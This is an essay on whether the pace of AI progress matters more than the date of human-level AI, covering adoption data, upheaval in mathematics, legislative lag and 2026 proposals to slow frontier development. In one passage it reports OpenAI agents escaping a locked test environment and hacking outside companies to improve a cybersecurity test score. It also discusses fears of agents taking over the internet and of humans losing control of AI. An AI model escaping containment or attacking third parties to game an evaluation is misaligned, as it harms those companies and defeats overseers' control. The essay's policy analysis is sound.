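Critics object that software spreads faster than machinery. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, while a company can give every employee a new model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but call it "deployment", which they think only slightly speeds up the rest of adoption. They point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began selecting the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. This supports their view that products matter as much as models, but it also shows that one software update can remove a barrier that had looked like a stubborn habit.

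The available data place AI somewhere between the two positions. Electric motors went from 5% to 50% of factory power in about twenty years, doubling roughly every six years. AI's share of work hours has been doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate it would reach 50% by about 2033. That projection is optimistic, because growth usually slows as a technology spreads. Even so, AI appears to be spreading about two and a half times as fast as the electric motor did, and its abilities are growing many times faster than its use.

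A second problem for the view is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else. They build the models, know them best and can reorganise their research as they like, so all four stages can take place within one firm in a few months. If automated AI research soon leads to AI that matches experts in every field, as Patel expects, the surveys of ordinary offices are measuring the wrong workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whatever these companies build still has to reach the public through the slow stages. That answer is good for jobs and growth but weaker for an AI that nobody can control, since such an AI might do harm before anyone adopts it.

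Misuse doesn't depend on broad adoption either. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. A criminal with a similar tool can attack a hospital whether or not the hospital uses AI. Defenders can use AI too, but they have to get repairs approved, tested and installed on old machines, so slow adoption holds them back more than it does the attacker. *AI is not normal technology* warns against slowing defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. It also argues that gradual early effects don't prove AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

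Williams shares many of the sceptics' doubts but thinks their best arguments only concern speed and scale. Those arguments suggest that AI will transform society more slowly and unevenly than its most excited forecasters believe, not that it won't transform society at all.

National statistics can therefore show that most workplaces have had more time to adjust than the benchmarks suggest, but they can't show that the alarm over speed is misplaced. They wouldn't reveal a dangerous system inside one company or the upheaval of a small profession. If AI put every mathematician in the United States out of work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

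### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has changed within months. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. It took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had publicly guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

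Young mathematicians were already worried. Three doctoral students at MIT had planned a small questionnaire for a letter to their department, but it spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered. The results came out on 29 October, before the Riemann proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* report these answers:

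| Subject | Worse | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

They use AI anyway. Of those who described their use, 85% search the literature with it, 68% look for errors, 54% prove specific results, and 13% have had it write complete proofs. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of the users pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on it out of modest stipends. Many fear falling behind colleagues who use the best models. Some have stopped talking about unfinished work, because a colleague could give the problem to an AI and solve it first. One respondent described a visitor who heard about a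 problem the group was working on and came back with an AI's proof.

The survey has limits. Respondents volunteered, and worried people had more reason to do so. The survey also measures intentions, and although 81% had considered changing their plans, only 8% had decided to. Some of the others may feel differently in a year.

Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to change. A computer can check a proof, no regulator has to approve it, and a student with a subscription can start using AI without anyone's permission. Few of these conditions hold in a hospital or a bank, so the same upheaval may not reach them as quickly.

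But universities still hire mathematicians and award tenure much as they did before, and mathematicians disagree about what should change. *Math after AI* (2026) describes one mathematician who has called for departments to reserve jobs for people who avoid AI, while Tao thinks mathematicians must give up old assumptions about intellect. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career", but wants mathematicians to decide what to protect before it is lost for good. Doctoral students, who don't have an established career like Baker's, have to choose a thesis topic before anyone knows what departments will reward.

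Courtesy can sometimes make up for a lack of rules. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a researcher who used an OpenAI model and a supercomputer to finish in 43 hours a calculation that another team was still working on. That team would have needed months to develop the method. The researcher invited the team to co-write the paper, though no rule required it.

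Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow institutions as a buffer that gives society time to respond. But in mathematics, slow institutions make rapid AI progress harder to bear, because young researchers are competing under rules made for a field in which a proof took months or years.

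## The argument that speed matters more than the date

Doctoral students in mathematics had only months to adjust once AI began doing their kind of work. People who fear the speed of AI progress expect the same squeeze in matters of public safety. Their argument has three premises:

1. Safeguards and laws take a roughly fixed time to build, however fast AI improves.
2. People mostly start building them once they can see signs of danger.
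3. Faster progress shortens the time between those signs and serious harm.

If a response takes three years, signs that appear five years before the harm leave society two years to spare, while signs that appear only one year before mean the response comes two years late. This calculation does not depend on the calendar year, so someone can accept the argument without any opinion on whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

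### How long a response takes

A major law can realistically take three years to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had barely covered. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

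Governments can move faster when they are frightened. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. But Congress already knew how to send people money. Nobody has a dependable method for controlling an AI much more capable than its makers, and legislators can't speed up the research needed to find one just by voting. The claim that responses take a fixed time is therefore more convincing for technical safeguards than for emergency laws.

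AI might also speed up the response. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. AI systems can already find faults in software and help with safety research. But they can't do much to shorten elections, court cases or treaty negotiations, and people can rely on an AI's safety research only if they can check it.

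### Waiting for a sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the best-known account of why people wait. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

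Yudkowsky expected no moment when people would generally agree that AGI was close. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. And whatever AI achieves, someone can point to something it still can't do.

An incident in July 2026 came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give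 society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

The incident alarmed the people who build AI much more than it alarmed legislators. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. It also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Legislators can't respond to signs that only employees see, so the public may get even less warning than the pace of released models suggests.

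### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought examine what very fast progress would do to human institutions. They think AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in a decade, while people would still make decisions at about their present speed.

If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. The 23 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been little more than two. While a legislature spent three years on a bill, technology could have advanced from its 1965 level to its 1995 level.

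MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that many problems would arrive together, including new weapons, attempts to seize power with AI's help, and the question of how to treat AI systems that might have interests of their own. Solving the problem of controlling AI would not solve the others. People would also have to make some of the decisions before they had a trustworthy superintelligence, so they could not leave them all to one.

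This part of the argument doesn't require a sudden jump. Legislators would still fall behind if progress ran steadily at ten times today's speed for the whole decade.

### Is fifty years any comfort?

In a 2016 TED talk, the neuroscientist Sam Harris complained that AI researchers reassure people by saying that human-level AI is 50 or 100 years away. He thought this missed the point, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such AI safely. He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which an alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in fifty years. In Russell's own version, in *Human Compatible* (2019), humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message. Harris argued that people would surely feel more urgency about the aliens than they do about AI.

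The alien message is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that speed matters more than the date. The aliens announce their arrival decades ahead, a warning that a fast takeoff might not give. Harris said that the rate of progress didn't matter as long as progress continued. His argument depends on how hard the safety problem is. Fifty years is too short for a problem that takes sixty to solve, whatever the speed of progress, but plenty for one that takes five, provided somebody starts.

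Harris's point also applies to many sceptics. Those who, like Williams, mainly doubt how fast and how far AI will go still have to prepare, though they have more time.

Sam Altman ranked speed above the date. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), he considered four combinations of early or late arrival and slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest. He thought an early arrival would make coordination easier, and would also make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be fewer spare chips.

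Suppose one AI researcher needs 1,000 chips to run. If companies develop it when they own 10 million chips, they can run 10,000 copies. If they develop it twenty years later, when they own a billion, they can run a million copies on the first day. Researchers call this surplus of chips a compute overhang.

The weakness of this argument is that chip makers build factories largely because AI companies keep ordering chips, so slower AI development would probably mean fewer chips too. A company that rushes to reach human-level AI sooner also spends money and makes discoveries that can speed up later progress. In early 2024 the press reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would reduce the shortage that was supposed to keep the takeoff slow.

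### Two invented arrivals

Two invented cases show how a later arrival date can be worse. In both, AI's ability is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is human level. Legislators start work on a law when AI reaches 50 and take three years to finish it.

In the gradual case, AI starts at 0 in 2020 and gains ten points a year. In the sudden case, it stays at 30 until the start of 2049 and then rises to 100 within a year.

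| | Gradual | Sudden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reaches 50 | January 2025 | April 2049 |
| AI reaches human level | January 2030 | January 2050 |
| Law takes effect | January 2028 | April 2052 |
| Result | Two years early | More than two years late |

In the gradual case, legislators can watch how the law works for two years and begin to correct it, but in the sudden case, AI goes from the first alarming sign to human level in less than nine months. If an uncontrolled human-level AI could do irreversible harm, the sudden case is more dangerous, even though human-level AI arrives twenty years later.

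That conclusion holds only if legislators wait for AI to reach 50. In the sudden case, they could start at any time before January 2047 and still finish by the start of 2050. A law passed in 2035 would by then have been in force for fifteen years. People who use the earlier decades well are better off in the sudden case, because they have more time to do research, negotiate and make mistakes.

A law written in 2035 might fit the AI of 2050 badly. Legislators could reduce that problem by passing a law that takes effect automatically when AI reaches 50. In the sudden case, it would take effect in April 2049, with more than eight months left. Legislators would still need inspectors who could tell that AI had reached 50.

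Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such triggers in advance, though to prompt reviews of plans rather than to impose laws. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that largely automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. In the sudden case, someone reviewing AI each January would find it at 30 one year and at 100 the next.

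### Does Hinton's extrapolation need acceleration?

Hinton's advice to project the past five years' change in AI forward requires progress to continue at its past pace, but not to accelerate. How alarming the result is depends on whether one projects the same amount of improvement or the same ratio.

METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours in May 2026. If the horizon grew by as many hours over the next five years as it did over the previous five, it would reach about six hours at most by May 2031, which wouldn't frighten many people. If it doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's trends, it will grow about 380-fold in five years, to roughly 1,140 hours. An AI could then do tasks that take a skilled person almost seven months of work. Even if the doubling time lengthened to 14 months, the horizon would reach 58 hours, or about a week and a half of work.

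Hinton's concern therefore depends on steady percentage growth, and it would still hold if that growth slowed considerably. Steady growth can also leave too little time to respond. Suppose people become worried when AI can do a full day's work (8 hours), and serious danger begins when it can do a month's (167 hours). The length of the tasks AI can do would double about 4.4 times between those two points.

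| Doubling time | Time from a day's work to a month's | A law that takes three years is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 18 months | 18 months late |
| 7 months | 31 months | 5 months late |
| 12 months | 53 months | 17 months early |

The break-even point would be a doubling time of just over eight months. The thresholds are invented, but the table shows that doubling times can be short enough to cause the problem even if they stay constant. The evidence that they have recently shrunk strengthens the case but isn't essential to it.

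Steady growth has a great advantage over a sudden jump because people can see it coming. Anyone who trusts the trend can start preparing before AI can do a full day's work. Preparing in time becomes much harder if the growth rate itself changes because, as Mowshowitz points out, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

Hinton's extrapolation is also as much about the date as the speed. Extrapolating from past progress is a standard way to estimate when AI will reach a given level, so someone who finds the result alarming may be alarmed only because the date is close.

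### Growth curves flatten

No real quantity grows exponentially for ever, and early on, a curve that will soon level off can look the same as one that won't. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* considers one version of this objection, based on Toby Ord's observation that steady gains in a model's accuracy require exponentially more computing power. The essay replies that several long-running trends would all have to slow dramatically, and that even a 90% slowdown would allow an intelligence explosion.

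That reply may be right about an explosion, but it implies that progress could be much slower. If the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete rose from 4 months to 40, going from day-long tasks to month-long ones would take almost 15 years. Even if a law took three years to pass, legislators would have time to find its faults and replace it several times. A slowdown would therefore weaken the argument from speed well before it was severe enough to rule out human-level AI.

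Growth would have to flatten soon, however, and before AI is capable enough to be dangerous. It wouldn't help much if growth flattened after AI had far surpassed people.

### Speed brings benefits sooner

Delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

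About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would mean 20 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by a quarter of a percentage point would save the same number on average. By this rough calculation, a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than that.

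The result depends on what companies do with the year. If they use it to learn how to control their models, a reduction of a quarter of a point seems modest. If they train the same models in the same way twelve months later, the delay may not reduce the risk at all, and a less careful rival could take the lead in the meantime.

Slowing the development of the most advanced models would also delay fewer benefits than it might seem. People could keep using existing models, and if adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, much of what those models can do is still unused.

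### The date still matters

The date determines how much preparation is possible in total. At any given speed of progress, a later arrival is better, or at least no worse, for people who want to prepare. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to do much of the preparation in far less time, or AGI might arrive before they finish.

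But Amodei thinks extra time is more useful at some stages of AI development than at others. He believes a pause in 2023, when many people first proposed one, would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Slowing down to study their risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

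If Amodei is right, safety research depends most on how long AI is capable enough to study but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that depends on the speed of progress. In the hypothetical cases, AI takes five years to go from 50 to 100 when progress is gradual and less than nine months when it is sudden, and the two quiet decades before 2049 don't make up for the difference.

Amodei's comparison has a limit, though, because much of the necessary work doesn't require advanced models. Governments can train inspectors, negotiate treaties, track chips and secure data centres years in advance. The date matters more than the speed for those jobs, and diplomats and regulators could have used time that looked useless in 2023.

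Nobody knows the date or the speed well enough to plan for only one possibility. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when things take longer.

### Danger without an explosion

Almost every discussion of AI safety that the economics writer Noah Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself, and whether companies should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 he suggested that this might be the wrong way to think about safety.

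There is a good case for that doubt. OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without any intelligence explosion. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Speed still matters in Amodei's example because the first incident was harmless enough to learn from, and slower progress would give companies longer to apply the lessons before the next one. But the argument from speed doesn't imply that people are safe if the explosion never comes. A slowdown at the leading companies also wouldn't remove the dangers of existing models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify.

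### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

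The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, though they disagreed among themselves about other things. The request follows from the claim that safeguards take a long time to build. If a slowdown might be needed at short notice, someone has to prepare the means beforehand.

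Any company or country that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors, according to the passage of the letter quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two companies might both prefer a slower race, but both go fast because each does better that way whatever the other does. Hinton saw the same obstacle in 2023. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect that to happen, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, though he hoped countries would cooperate against a threat they all shared.

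Amodei made his first proposals on 12 September. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which could let them see dangerous signs inside a company before the public did. Democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed within hours, and on 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

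On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader powers to control the pace. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

The speed limit is the proposal most directly aimed at an intelligence explosion. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The effect of a wait depends on how fast the models are already coming:

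| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |

A fixed wait for each generation of AI hardly affects slow development but greatly delays an intelligence explosion. Ten generations that took five days each would finish in 50 days with no wait, 190 days with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and about two years and seven months with a 90-day wait. These figures assume that the company does nothing during the wait. It could keep working with its older models, so the true delay would be shorter.

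Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. This is some evidence that a company can use even a short delay well, although the number of problems is a poor measure of how serious they were.

Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. They want companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, VandeHei and Allen report. Unlike a waiting period, which guarantees a fixed amount of time that may be too short, these thresholds would allow as much time as the safeguards take, but only if companies can agree on what counts as proof.

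### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has opposed these plans since September. His first objection is that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

Anthropic's delays show that he is partly right. They also show how little a company will do alone, since its wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

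Sacks's more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but startups can't. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million.

The obvious answer is to exempt small companies, but legislators would have to decide where to draw the line. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and said Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier. He has a point, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed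 threshold will cover smaller companies every year. Legislators could raise the threshold over time, but smaller models can be dangerous too, especially once people have removed their safeguards.

Other parts of Amodei's plan fit less well with the charge that Anthropic wants protection from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would more likely ask for a single weak national law and a shield from lawsuits. Anthropic could still benefit from the plan, whatever its motives.

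Some critics distrust Anthropic and want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but thinks they are not enough. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead in both capability and safety pushes its rivals to go faster too.

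In a debate with Ege Erdil and Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo said that people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's subtitle for the episode gives one reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

A pause that the public doesn't understand might collapse before it achieved much. But waiting for the public to understand it better means waiting for clearer signs of danger, and if AI is progressing as fast as Kokotajlo believes, those signs may come too late for anyone to organise a pause.
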